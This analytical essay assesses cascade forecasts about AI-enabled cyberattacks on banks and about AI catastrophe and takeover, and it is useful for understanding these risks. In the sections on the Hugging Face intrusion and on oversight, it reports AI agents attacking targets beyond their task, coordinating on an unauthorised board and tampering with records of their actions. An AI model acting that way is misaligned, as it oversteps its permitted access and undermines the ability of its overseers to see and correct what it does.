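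I expect human reactions to matter a lot, but they are the hardest condition to test. A USGS forecast doesn't change how rock behaves, but people who hear that cases are about to soar may stay at home and make the forecast wrong. Cramer and colleagues list this feedback among the challenges of forecasting an epidemic, but they don't measure its effect. This feedback can't explain all the failures, because the influenza forecasts also failed in late 2022, with little sign that the public was reacting to them. Researchers could learn more by comparing forecasts that officials published with similar ones they kept private.

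A handful of cases can't show how much each of these conditions contributes, because aftershock forecasts meet almost all of them and domino theories meet almost none. Even so, a forecast that fails several of them deserves much less trust than one that meets them.

### A checklist for any cascade forecast

1. Is the forecaster predicting how much will fail, or exactly what will fail next? Be more sceptical of the second.
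2. How many comparable first failures has anyone counted, including those that did not spread?
3. How many steps and how much time lie between the first failure and the predicted harm, and does the forecaster become less certain along the way?
4. Is the system changing faster now than it was when people collected the data?
5. Has the forecaster published similar forecasts before, and did they beat a simple baseline?
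6. What result in the next few weeks or months would show that the forecast is going wrong?
7. Who will act differently after hearing the forecast, and has the forecaster allowed for that?

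## Could an AI-enabled cyberattack spread into a financial crisis?

In 2026 three financial bodies warned that attackers using frontier AI could disrupt many banks at once, and that the disruption could grow into a financial crisis. No cyberattack has caused a financial crisis, so the forecast has no base rate and depends on the evidence for each step from attack to crisis.

The first warning came on 7 May 2026, when the International Monetary Fund (IMF) published *Financial stability risks mount as artificial intelligence fuels cyberattacks*. A month earlier, the AI company Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding software flaws that Anthropic let only selected organisations use it. The IMF argued that attackers could soon exploit flaws in common software faster than banks can repair them. It said an attack that hit several institutions at once could undermine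 confidence, disrupt payments, cause cash shortages and force asset sales.

The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). Its *Warning on systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026), dated 25 June and published on 7 July, describes damage that spreads quickly between institutions and ends in "systemic disruption and loss of confidence".

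Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, gave the third warning in August as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates national financial authorities. He told the G20's finance ministers and central bank governors that frontier AI may change the speed, scale and economics of cyber risk enough to undermine confidence across the whole market (FSB, 2026).

Together the warnings describe five links.

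| Link | Main basis |
|---|---|
| Models find and exploit flaws faster | Measured, mostly in tests |
| Many institutions share software and providers | Partly measured |
| An attack disrupts several of them at once | Judged, though an accident has done it |
| Payments and funding seize up | Modelled, plus one well-studied attack |
| Confidence fails across borders | Judged |

The first three links together make up a common-cause failure, and the IMF writes of "correlated failures". The actual cascade starts at the fourth link, when a bank that can't make its payments leaves others short of money.

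The three warnings are also not fully independent of one another. The IMF and the ESRB both drew heavily on reports about Mythos, and some central banks belong to both the ESRB and the FSB. If those reports overstate what the models can do, the warnings share the error.

### How fast are attackers gaining?

The best measurements come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. One of its tests simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. Models released at the end of 2025 completed 34% of it on average, according to the ESRB's *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026), the analysis behind the warning. Within months, the newest models could finish all 32 steps. In the IMF staff note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the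 Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) report that Mythos was the first to do so without human help.

A later AISI test also bears on the second link. In September the institute reported on GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model it had tested before release in a fully simulated environment, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, Astra completed an unrequested attack through a software supplier on targets outside its task, according to The Next Web. An earlier OpenAI model did so in 6.3% of runs.

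A simulated company is easier to study than a real bank but probably also easier to break into, and there is less evidence from real attacks. Adrian and colleagues cite the security company CrowdStrike, which reported that activity by attackers using AI rose by 89% between 2024 and 2025. It also found that the average time intruders needed to move beyond the first machine they entered fell by 65%, to 29 minutes. CrowdStrike sells protection against such attacks, and part of the 89% increase may come from better detection of AI use. Both figures predate Mythos.

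The Record's *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* reported that companies such as Microsoft were issuing more patches (software repairs) by late August, but that nobody had yet seen attackers exploit the newly disclosed flaws widely. The IMF pointed out that few people had access to the most capable models, and that closed software written for the financial industry is harder to attack than open-source code. It expected both protections to erode quickly.

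The ESRB worries most that defenders will have less time to fix software flaws before attackers use them. When researchers find a serious flaw, they often give the software's maker 90 days to fix it before they publish. Turning a flaw into a working attack used to take experts days or weeks, and the ESRB says AI models can now do it in minutes or hours. A patch can also help attackers, because it shows which part of the code was weak.

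Suppose a bank takes 14 days to test and install each patch. If attackers need ten days to turn the patch into an attack, the bank is exposed for four days. If they need one day, it is exposed for 13, although the number of flaws hasn't changed. The bank could skip testing and install each patch within a day, but an untested patch could cause an outage, as a faulty CrowdStrike update did in 2024.

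### Do the same models help defenders more?

Banks can use the models to find their own flaws before attackers do, and Anthropic and OpenAI both gave selected companies early access for this purpose. The ESRB expects defenders to gain more than attackers in the long run, but it thinks attackers will have the advantage for the next few years. It reasonably points out that a bank, unlike an attacker, has to keep its services running while it makes repairs, wait for its suppliers, and maintain old systems whose designers gave little thought to security.

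However, this is a judgement about who will move faster, and none of the three bodies cites a measurement of it. *A Mythos moment* (2026), a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, says the answer depends on who can get the best tools, who can afford the computing power to run them, and what each side stands to gain. Access was already a problem by July, when the ESRB reported that Anthropic had suspended its early-access programme, citing US export controls.

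The share of banks still unpatched when the first working attack appears would be a more useful figure for judging whether an attack could spread than the growing number of patches. Each patch protects the banks that install it, but it also reveals the flaw to attackers, who can then target banks that haven't.

### From one flaw to many banks

Shared software can make an attack more likely to stop many banks at once, even if it doesn't change the average number stopped. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of stopping each of ten banks. If the banks use unrelated software, the chance that at least five stop is about 0.16%. If they all use the same program, and the attacker has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that stops all ten, the chance that at least five stop is 10%. The average number of stopped banks is one in both cases.

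Real banks lie somewhere in between, and regulators don't know exactly where. EU rules require most financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, but the ESRB warns that these registers may miss suppliers further down the chain and the open-source code that many products contain. Adrian and colleagues find few standard measures of how much the industry depends on any one provider.

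A European Central Bank (ECB) report gives the best recent count of cyber incidents at euro area banks. About a third of those between the start of 2025 and September 2026 originated with outside providers, according to Income Magazine's *BCE*. Malicious acts made up a fairly small share of the major incidents, and most had little effect. The ECB added that large providers may make banks safer, because those providers often have privileged access to the newest AI models.

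These figures support the second link and count against the third, at least for attacks so far. The ESRB agrees that past incidents mostly stayed within one institution. It argues that the financial system was safe because advanced attacks were expensive and seldom overlapped, and that AI will make them cheap. If so, past attacks are a poor guide to future ones, but lower costs alone don't give anyone a reason to attack many banks on the same day.

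The ESRB's scenarios show why the attackers' motive matters. In the first, criminals steal from small banks and cryptocurrency firms. Some victims go bankrupt and customers move their money to larger banks, but the wider system keeps working. In the second, foreign intelligence services spy on big banks for months and take care not to disturb anything.

Only the third scenario ends in systemic damage. A state obtains a powerful model, and intelligence agencies wrongly conclude that it will attack the defence and energy industries. The state instead breaks into payment and settlement systems. The backup arrangements fail, a disinformation campaign adds to the panic, and the state leaks the model so that criminals can join in. The ESRB rightly presents this as an illustration "without any implied likelihood". Readers of such a detailed story may commit the conjunction fallacy, judging the whole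 sequence to be more likely than one of its parts. But an attack could also do serious damage without several of these steps.

### When payments stop

One real attack tested the fourth link. *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability*, a 2022 paper by the economists Antonis Kotidis and Stacey Schreft, studies an attack that disabled a technology company serving American banks for several days. The company's customers could send fewer payments, so other banks received less money than usual and risked being unable to make their own payments. Those banks drew on their reserves or borrowed, some of them from the Federal Reserve, which could also extend the hours for sending payments. The disruption did not spread beyond this second group of banks.

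Simulations suggest that a larger attack would be harder to absorb. Thomas Eisenbach, Anna Kovner and Michael Junho Lee of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimated that if any one of the five most active US banks could not send payments, the effects would reach 38% of the payment network on average. The disruption grew much larger if the other banks responded by holding on to their cash. Like the models of lending between banks, this forecast depends on how people behave when they are frightened.

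Payment systems have also failed by accident. Adrian and colleagues cite a 2025 outage in the euro area's TARGET services and a 2023 fault in the Bank of England's system for large payments, and conclude that operational problems can spill over into core markets. This is true, but operators restored both systems within about a day, and neither failure set off a crisis.

A central bank can lend to a bank that is short of cash for a day, but a loan would not restore destroyed records of what the bank owes each customer. The Record describes a scenario in Britain's National Risk Register in which attackers overwrite data throughout the financial infrastructure. Repairs could take years, and customers who no longer trusted their balances might withdraw their money. None of the real cases above shows whether such an attack would cause a financial crisis. That depends mainly on whether banks keep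 clean copies of their data that an intruder can't reach.

### Would confidence fail?

The last step, from a cyberattack to a run on banks, has the least evidence behind it. Fear can cause a run, as it did in 2008 when lenders withdrew funding from banks because of doubt alone. But those lenders doubted whether the banks were solvent. A customer who can't use her card for a day may be angry without thinking that the bank has lost her money.

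The timing of an attack probably matters more than its size. The FSB (2026) reports that Bailey's letter also covered heavy borrowing by investors, high share prices and strained government debt markets, any of which could worsen a market fall. The effects of an outage in calm markets are therefore a poor guide to the effects of the same outage during a sell-off.

Bailey also wrote that the risks "will not respect national borders" (Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). A software flaw crosses borders easily because banks in many countries use the same products. For panic to spread from Frankfurt to Madrid, depositors in Madrid have to decide that an attack on a Frankfurt bank means their own bank may be at risk, and they are more likely to think so if both banks use the same supplier.

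Many cyberattacks cause no panic because the public doesn't know about them at the time. Newmoney's *Τράπεζες* reports that a Cypriot bank was under attack for 200 hours in the third quarter of 2026, and that the public learned of it only later. Secrecy may prevent a bank run, but it also leaves forecasters with an incomplete record of attacks.

Authorities can also affect whether a payment outage leads to a rush for cash. Income Magazine reports that the ECB wants banks to tell customers to keep enough cash for an outage. Households with some cash at home have less reason to rush to a cash machine. But if everyone followed the advice in the same week, they could cause the shortage they were preparing for, as happened on a small scale with Y2K.

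### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for many other organisations. The agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, belonged to OpenAI and were taking part in a test of their hacking ability. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack.

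This is strong evidence for the first link, because the target was a real company. It is also relevant to the second link, because Hugging Face is the kind of shared provider that regulators worry about. An intruder who altered the files it hosts could reach many of its users at once. But there is no sign that the intrusion interrupted a bank or a payment system.

Why the attack stopped is less clear. According to OpenAI's technical report, it lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI did not find that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July. Its later efforts to contain them therefore can't explain why the attack ended. METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scoring worked. If so, they had little reason to go on to Hugging Face's users, which may be why the attack spread no further. An attacker's lack of motive is a much less dependable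 safeguard than a barrier that holds, because a criminal or a hostile state in the same position might have continued.

Anthropic disclosed a similar set of incidents on 30 July. Its models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests, and a malicious software package made by one of the models ran on 15 systems, the Anadolu Agency reported. That count measures how far one failure of this kind spread, but it is of little use for estimating how far a package designed to reach banks would spread.

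### Shared models and interacting agents

Besides its use in cyberattacks and defense, AI helps banks detect fraud, check compliance and answer customers, which could create new ways for failures to spread. Official documents mostly list the possibilities. Adrian and colleagues, for example, warn that widely used models could fail in the same way at many firms, but they don't estimate how often this would happen.

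Some experimental evidence suggests that AI models share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, a 2025 study of more than 350 models, found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one set of questions. Two models picking at random from three wrong answers would agree 33% of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. A bank that buys a second model as a backup may therefore get less protection than it expects. But a wrong answer on a test doesn't mean a payment would fail, and nobody has shown that such errors have disrupted several banks at once.

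People also fear that AI traders would all sell at once. Two Federal Reserve economists, Anne Lundgaard Hansen and Seung Jung Lee, tested this by running a classic herd-behaviour experiment on language models. The models copied other traders less than people do and relied more on their own information, which should make bubbles less likely. They followed the herd when the researchers told them to maximise profit and herding was the best strategy. The result is evidence against the simplest version of the fear, but the experiment did not test how models trade other people's money in a falling market.

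Agents that talk to one another could pass on a failure directly, which would be a true cascade. *Agent Smith*, a 2024 paper, simulated up to a million agents chatting in pairs and found that a manipulated image given to one agent could spread to nearly all of them. If the number of affected agents doubles with every round of conversation, it passes a million after 20 rounds. But a filter that blocked most transfers could push the propagation rate below one, and the spread would die out. The simulation also used a much older model than those of 2026, and no bank connects its agents at random to a million outside agents.

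The Hugging Face agents are a real example, but a hard one to interpret. They exchanged an average of nearly 60 messages and files each, so one agent may well have persuaded another to join in. They also had a similar task and a common developer, so many of them might have done the same thing without any messages. About 500 did not take part, so researchers could learn a good deal by checking whether agents that had read the board were more likely to join than those that had not. Cutting agents off from one another would be an effective defence if the messages made the difference, but the developer would have to change the model if the agents simply shared a disposition.

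### What the warnings led to

All three bodies wanted financial firms to prepare for attacks that succeed, by limiting how far an intruder can get and by practising recovery. They differed more on access to the models. Bailey asked governments to support "safe and responsible" release. The ESRB wanted the EU to have timely access to new models so that its banks would not fall behind. The IMF doubted that temporary limits on access could replace lasting defences. Restricting a model's release keeps it from many defenders as well as attackers, so people who agree about the first link can still disagree about what to do.

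The most concrete result was a letter the ECB sent on 7 July, the day the ESRB published its warning, to the roughly 110 banks it supervises directly. Pape (2026) reports in *ECB tells banks* that these included the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley. The ECB asked each bank for an action plan by 31 October. According to OKdiario's *El BCE aumenta la presión sobre los bancos*, the plans had to cover faster patching, better detection with AI tools, closer checks on suppliers, and stronger backup and recovery. Most of these measures would also help during an ordinary outage at a supplier, which appears to be more common than an attack, based on the ECB's own figures.

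Frank Elderson, a member of the ECB's executive board, said he wanted to create a sense of urgency, not alarm. An unnamed executive at a large European bank was more alarmed, fearing serious damage to financial markets within six months, according to a Reuters report relayed by OKdiario. That forecast has a deadline, but nobody can hold the executive to it without a name or a probability.

Authorities elsewhere moved more cautiously. British supervisors encouraged large banks to consider recovery systems that are completely separate from their main ones, but did not plan to require them. In the United States, three banking regulators questioned banks of all sizes about how they control AI.

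Newmoney reports that the banks have since responded to the ECB with measures such as mapping every system that outsiders can reach and replacing equipment that no longer receives security updates. The ECB was also preparing a letter asking banks to upgrade their encryption faster, according to myportal.gr's *ΕΚΤ*, citing the Financial Times. American agencies had said there was no immediate, widespread threat to encryption. A rushed upgrade could cost banks worldwide up to $25 billion, about twice as much as a more gradual one.

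Walker (2026), in *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*, reports that the ECB's annual review in November found such weaknesses at 92% of lenders and that nearly three-quarters received poor scores. The 92% figure supports the ECB's decision to ask banks for plans, but it came too soon to show whether the plans work. It is also a poor measure of the chance of a crisis, because nearly every bank has a weakness and most incidents do little harm. The Y2K coordinators' question, "So what?", applies here too. The ECB's supervisors will now discuss each plan with the bank. They could ask every bank how many days it takes to install an urgent patch, how many hours it would need to restore its accounts from a clean copy, and which supplier's failure would stop it from operating. Comparing the answers would show how many banks would stop operating together.

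## How well supported are the longer chains that lead to AI catastrophe?

The longer forecasts end with people permanently losing control of the world to AI systems, which has no precedent, unlike the financial crises that governments have faced before. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the best-known early version as a chain of six premises. Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wanted to know how likely an existential catastrophe of this kind (roughly, the destruction of humanity's long-term potential) was by 2070.

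The systems he had in mind would beat the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or military strategy. They would also make plans and understand how gaining power could help those plans succeed. He did not produce the last column of the table, which is derived from his figures.

| Premise | Link probability | Chance of catastrophe once this premise and all earlier ones are true |
|---|---|---|
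| 1. Such systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 7.9% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 9.9% |
| 3. Safe versions are much harder to build than versions that would seek power but still look attractive to use | 40% | 24.7% |
| 4. Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 38% |
| 5. This grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 95% |
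| 6. That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 100% |

Multiplying the six probabilities gives about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. If faster AI progress affects only the first two premises, it can't explain the whole increase, because even certainty about both would give only 9.9%. He must also have become more worried about a later step, or about routes outside the six premises. Faster progress could have contributed to that worry too, because he had counted the decades before 2070 as time to learn how to build safe systems.

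He told readers to hold the numbers "very lightly". When he tried low and high values for the premises, the overall probability ranged from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He knew about the multiple-stage fallacy, and a version he tried with only three premises also gave about 5%. But he had deliberately kept his figures consistent, so the second result is a weak check on the first.

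In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland objected that Carlsmith considered how the world might avoid catastrophe rather than what it must achieve to be safe, which may push estimates down. Suppose safety requires four achievements, each with an 80% chance given the ones before. The chance of all four is 41%, which leaves a 59% chance of falling short. An outcome tends to look unlikely when a forecaster splits it into steps, so it is worth splitting both safety and catastrophe this way and checking whether the answers agree.

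### How much AI research does AI do?

Carlsmith put little weight on AI systems speeding up AI research, but by 2026 this possibility had become central to the case for slowing AI development. In this chain, AI automates AI research, progress speeds up, the systems advance beyond people's ability to oversee them, and severe harm follows. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in his September essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that AI was starting to improve itself across the industry. He called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. A second essay set out what he thinks AI legislation should include, according to Mowshowitz's *AI #197* (2026).

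*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) reviews the evidence for this chain. In the paper, an intelligence explosion means AI speeding up its own progress so much that years of advances take months or less. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic.

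There is good evidence for the first link. According to Chan and colleagues, AI wrote a low single-digit percentage of Anthropic's approved code in January 2025 and more than 80% in May 2026. AI carried out 1% of the company's research and development with only broad human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. Both sets of figures come from Anthropic, and the second is based on ratings made by its own models.

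Neither figure shows how much faster the research goes. If writing code takes half of a researcher's time and AI does all of it instantly, she works only twice as fast. The systems also still need help. GPT-6 fails some debugging tasks at OpenAI that experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

Full automation of AI research is an extrapolation. Chan and colleagues cite tentative projections that by mid-2028 AI will be able to carry out months-long research projects. In *Automating AI Research*, Clark (2026) gives a more than 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system will be able to build its own successor without human involvement. He has access to evidence that outsiders lack, but he also helps run a company whose value depends on such progress.

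### Is progress speeding up?

In September 2026 Anthropic reported no sustained doubling in its pace of progress. Two months later METR, which had sent researchers into the company, estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as it had historically. METR said it would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues' *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), a post by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, cites these estimates and calculates that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. Using the bottom of METR's range instead gives about 1.2 times.

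METR's estimate includes speeds well short of a doubling, so it does not directly contradict Anthropic's. METR's estimate is probably the best evidence that the second link has begun, because METR is independent and had access to the company. But it covers one company at one time, and the 80% is only a guess.

The writer Ramez Naam (2026) reads the evidence differently in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He used data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He found that the length of research task that OpenAI's systems could complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than popular forecasts had predicted. He argues that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong, and that real work is messier.

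Both findings could be correct. Naam used little or no Anthropic data because Anthropic had not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, so the two sides are mostly describing different companies. They are also measuring different things, and a company can speed up its research considerably with systems that handle only short tasks if its researchers have enough short tasks to hand over. Repeating METR's study at OpenAI would help show how much of the disagreement comes from each difference.

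### Would faster research keep getting faster?

A company that doubled its speed once would reach every later development sooner, but an explosion would require each improvement to speed up the next. Economists describe this with a number called r, the returns to research effort, which is roughly how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. It works much like a propagation rate. Once AI does all the research, progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows if it is below.

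In the simplest version of the model, an r of 1.2 means each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the one before. At 1.9 it takes 28% less, and at 0.8 it takes 19% more. A fairly small error in r can therefore change the forecast from slowing progress to an explosion.

Chan and colleagues cite estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace would increase tenfold within about 18 months of full automation. A year of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

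Other things may well slow or prevent this. Training a leading model can take three months or more, longer than those five weeks, although companies can also improve a model after its main training. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as ideas to test. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, an explosion driven by software alone is impossible if the computing power needed for experiments grows in proportion to the largest training runs. Nobody knows whether it does. The estimates of r also come from a period when people did most of the research.

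Theory can show which conditions would produce an explosion, but not whether those conditions hold. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which discoveries in one field make research in others more productive, and higher output pays for more research. In this model, the two feedback loops can outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. According to Chan and colleagues, who cite work on the economics of self-improvement by Tom Cunningham and others, the productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed for an explosion, but newer systems were probably getting close.

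### From faster progress to severe harm

There is some evidence that people can fail to oversee today's systems. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July also tried to tamper with records of what they had done, and OpenAI has found recent generations of its models harder to oversee. This evidence is a warning about current oversight, but the chain requires oversight to fall further behind as research speeds up. AI may also speed up work on oversight. Chan and colleagues cite a case in which AI systems found better solutions to a safety research problem than human experts did.

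They expect the balance to differ between fields. In cybersecurity, AI could find a flaw and write the fix equally quickly. In biology, AI could help design both a virus and a vaccine, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each recipient. This reasoning is plausible and suggests a forecaster should estimate the fourth step separately for each kind of harm.

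Chan and colleagues describe three dangers at the last step of the chain. New threats could arrive faster than society can adapt, people could lose control of AI systems, and whoever controlled the best systems could escape the usual checks on power. They explain how each could happen but don't give a probability for any of them. They also give reasons the harm might not follow. For example, AI might become superhuman in mathematics and hacking long before it does in everything else, which would give people time to respond.

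The automation has been observed, an acceleration has probably been measured at one company, and the explosion is extrapolated from models. The steps from there to catastrophe are mostly conjecture. That doesn't make them unlikely, but the strong evidence for automation adds little support for them.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, said in November that AI systems could take over within 6 to 12 months, and called for a pause. Few forecasters have predicted that the last step in these chains could come so soon. But Christiano said only that a takeover was possible, so a year without one would be weak evidence against him.

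### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, gives dates to a whole chain of events. It begins with unreliable AI assistants, moves through automated research in 2027, and has two endings, in one of which AI kills nearly everyone by 2030. The launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, still saw 2027 as the most likely year for an intelligence explosion, although his median forecast had moved to 2028. Other members' medians ran into the early 2030s. The post suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that the team expected about a 20% chance of events moving at least that fast.

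Early in 2026 the authors graded their predictions for 2025. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of their less measurable predictions were on course. At that pace, the events of the scenario's first two years would take just over three years. In November they found that AI, by METR's estimate, was already speeding up research as much as the scenario had predicted for five months later. Naam judged the scenario by the length of real research tasks and concluded that it overestimated what AI could do by a large and growing margin.

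The authors' own forecasts have moved a long way in both directions.

| Forecast published | What changed |
|---|---|
| December 2025 | A new model put full automation of coding 3 to 5 years later than the old one |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo moved his median for it from late 2029 to mid-2028 |
| August 2026 | Forecasts became slightly earlier |
| November 2026 | The team expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed down |

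The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) attributed the first change partly to a lower estimate of how much AI would speed up research before coding was fully automated. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) gave several reasons for the second, including faster growth in the length of tasks that models could complete. By August, the forecasters also had other methods. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) admitted that forecasting from task length had "huge weaknesses", since nobody knows how long a task AI would have to complete before it could replace programmers.

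These forecasters' dates have moved by years within a single year, so a government shouldn't rely on any one date. Forecasters should change their minds when the evidence changes, and these have been unusually open about doing so. Mowshowitz, who shares many of their fears, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He points out that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can shift the date dramatically.

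Even if every prediction in *AI 2027* had been correct so far, that would be little evidence for its ending. The early steps are about what AI can do and how much companies spend on it, while the later ones depend on what the systems are trying to achieve, whether anyone notices, and how governments react. Someone who expected equally fast progress but a good outcome would have made much the same predictions for 2025 and 2026, so the accuracy of those predictions can't show which view is right about 2030. That accuracy would be a reason to take *AI 2027* seriously on AI progress, but a much weaker reason to accept its view of how an AI system with great power would behave.

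### Catastrophe with and without a cascade

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October 2026 preprint by Sienicki and Sienicki, examines what evidence a chain like this would need. It separates an initial failure from its spread, the failure of attempts to stop it, the resulting catastrophe, and the failure to recover. Each step needs its own argument. They stress that interconnection alone does not show that a failure will spread. Electricity, communications and finance depend on one another, but a forecaster still has to explain which dependency would spread the damage and why the backups wouldn't stop it.

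Their point is consistent with the record of infrastructure failures, most of which stopped after a step or two. It also applies to stopping points that share a weakness, such as emergency plans that all rely on the same telephone network.

Even a worldwide catastrophe might not be permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki count three outcomes as existential, namely human extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future. The last of these needs no cascade at all. Governments and companies could hand decisions to AI systems one at a time, each for a sensible reason, until people had no realistic way to take them back. Their formula allows for both kinds of route:

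P(existential outcome) = P(catastrophe) × P(permanent loss, given the catastrophe) + P(permanent loss without a catastrophe)

Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 5% chance of a sudden AI catastrophe, that one in ten such catastrophes would be permanent, and that there is a 1% chance of gradually and permanently losing control. The total chance of a permanent disaster is then 0.5% plus 1%, or 1.5%. Preventing every sudden catastrophe would still leave the 1%, so a government that prepared only for sudden catastrophes would miss most of the permanent risk in this example.

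The gradual route is harder to test than a cascade because it may have no trigger to watch for and no single step where it could be stopped. People could also disagree for years about whether they had lost control or delegated it. Sienicki and Sienicki give no probability for either route and present no new data. Their analysis is more useful for finding gaps in a forecast than for deciding whether the forecast is true.

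### Are the probabilities worth anything?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that governments should ignore figures like Carlsmith's. They say a forecaster can justify a probability to a sceptic in only three ways, none of which works for existential risk from AI.

Forecasters can estimate a risk by counting similar cases, as insurers do with car accidents, or by reasoning from a well-tested theory. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that relates them to large ones. Extinction caused by AI has no close precedent. The extinction of animals and the effects of the industrial revolution provide little evidence about whether people could lose control of an AI system. Nobody has a theory of AI progress and government that is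 comparable to the physics of asteroid impacts.

The remaining basis for a forecast is personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that nobody can measure a forecaster's skill at judging very rare events, even if that forecaster has a good record. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability, and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. They calculate that we would need around 100 million forecasts from each to be 95% sure that the first would score better under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under the Brier score.

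Those figures assume that the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, as people in tournaments do, about 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. If every question were about an event with less than a 1% chance, about 1,000 would be enough. Skill at judging rare events is therefore hard but possible to measure. The more serious problem, which Narayanan and Kapoor raise first, is that someone who judged the chances of 1,000 rare floods and bankruptcies well might still have no idea how likely an AI takeover is.

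Defenders of these forecasts answer that everyone who takes a position on AI policy is already making one. Calling a risk "negligible" is also a forecast, but a vague one. Numbers let people track how opinion changes. On the forecasting website Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on 11 February 2022, 13 days before the invasion. That is a good argument for forecasting wars, but it supports forecasts of AI catastrophe less well, because forecasters had many past wars to learn from and found out within weeks whether they were right.

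Putting numbers on beliefs can also reveal contradictions. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a million, but says she would raise it to one in 1,000 if an AI-enabled cyberattack shut down the US power grid for a day. She gives that attack a 1% chance. Her figures can't all be right, because 1% of one in 1,000 is one in 100,000, ten times her original estimate. Nobody could have caught that mistake if she had only said "very unlikely". Even a poorly supported probability can help a person think clearly, but that doesn't mean a government should act on it.

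Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasts of AI milestones can be useful if the outcome is clear enough to score. By that standard, the AI Futures Project's main milestones are poorly defined. One of them, the superhuman AI researcher, arrives roughly when a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI ones. Outsiders can't observe this preference, and the company may not know it either.

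The two sides still reach different conclusions, but their practical recommendations have since moved a little closer. Chan and colleagues argue for urgent action without giving a probability of catastrophe, and want companies to report measurements such as the share of research done by AI. In their later essay "AI as Normal Technology", Narayanan and Kapoor still expected AI to spread through society slowly and opposed drastic restrictions, but they also wanted governments to collect better evidence. Both sides could use the same measurements. But Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk is also a forecast, and it has no more precedent than the ones they reject.

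### What experts and superforecasters expected

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and superforecasters to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The participants spent months trying to persuade one another, and could win money for doing so, but few changed their minds.

| Group | Lower quarter of estimates | Median | Upper quarter of estimates |
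|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% or less | 3% | 12% or more |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38% | 1% or more |

The experts' median estimate is eight times the superforecasters'. Narayanan and Kapoor put the high end of the experts' estimates at least 100 times above the low end of the superforecasters'. They suspect that even the lower figures are too high, because people who fear AI are more likely to study it or to take up forecasting. Carlsmith acknowledged a similar problem in his own case, since most of the people he discussed the subject with were already worried about it.

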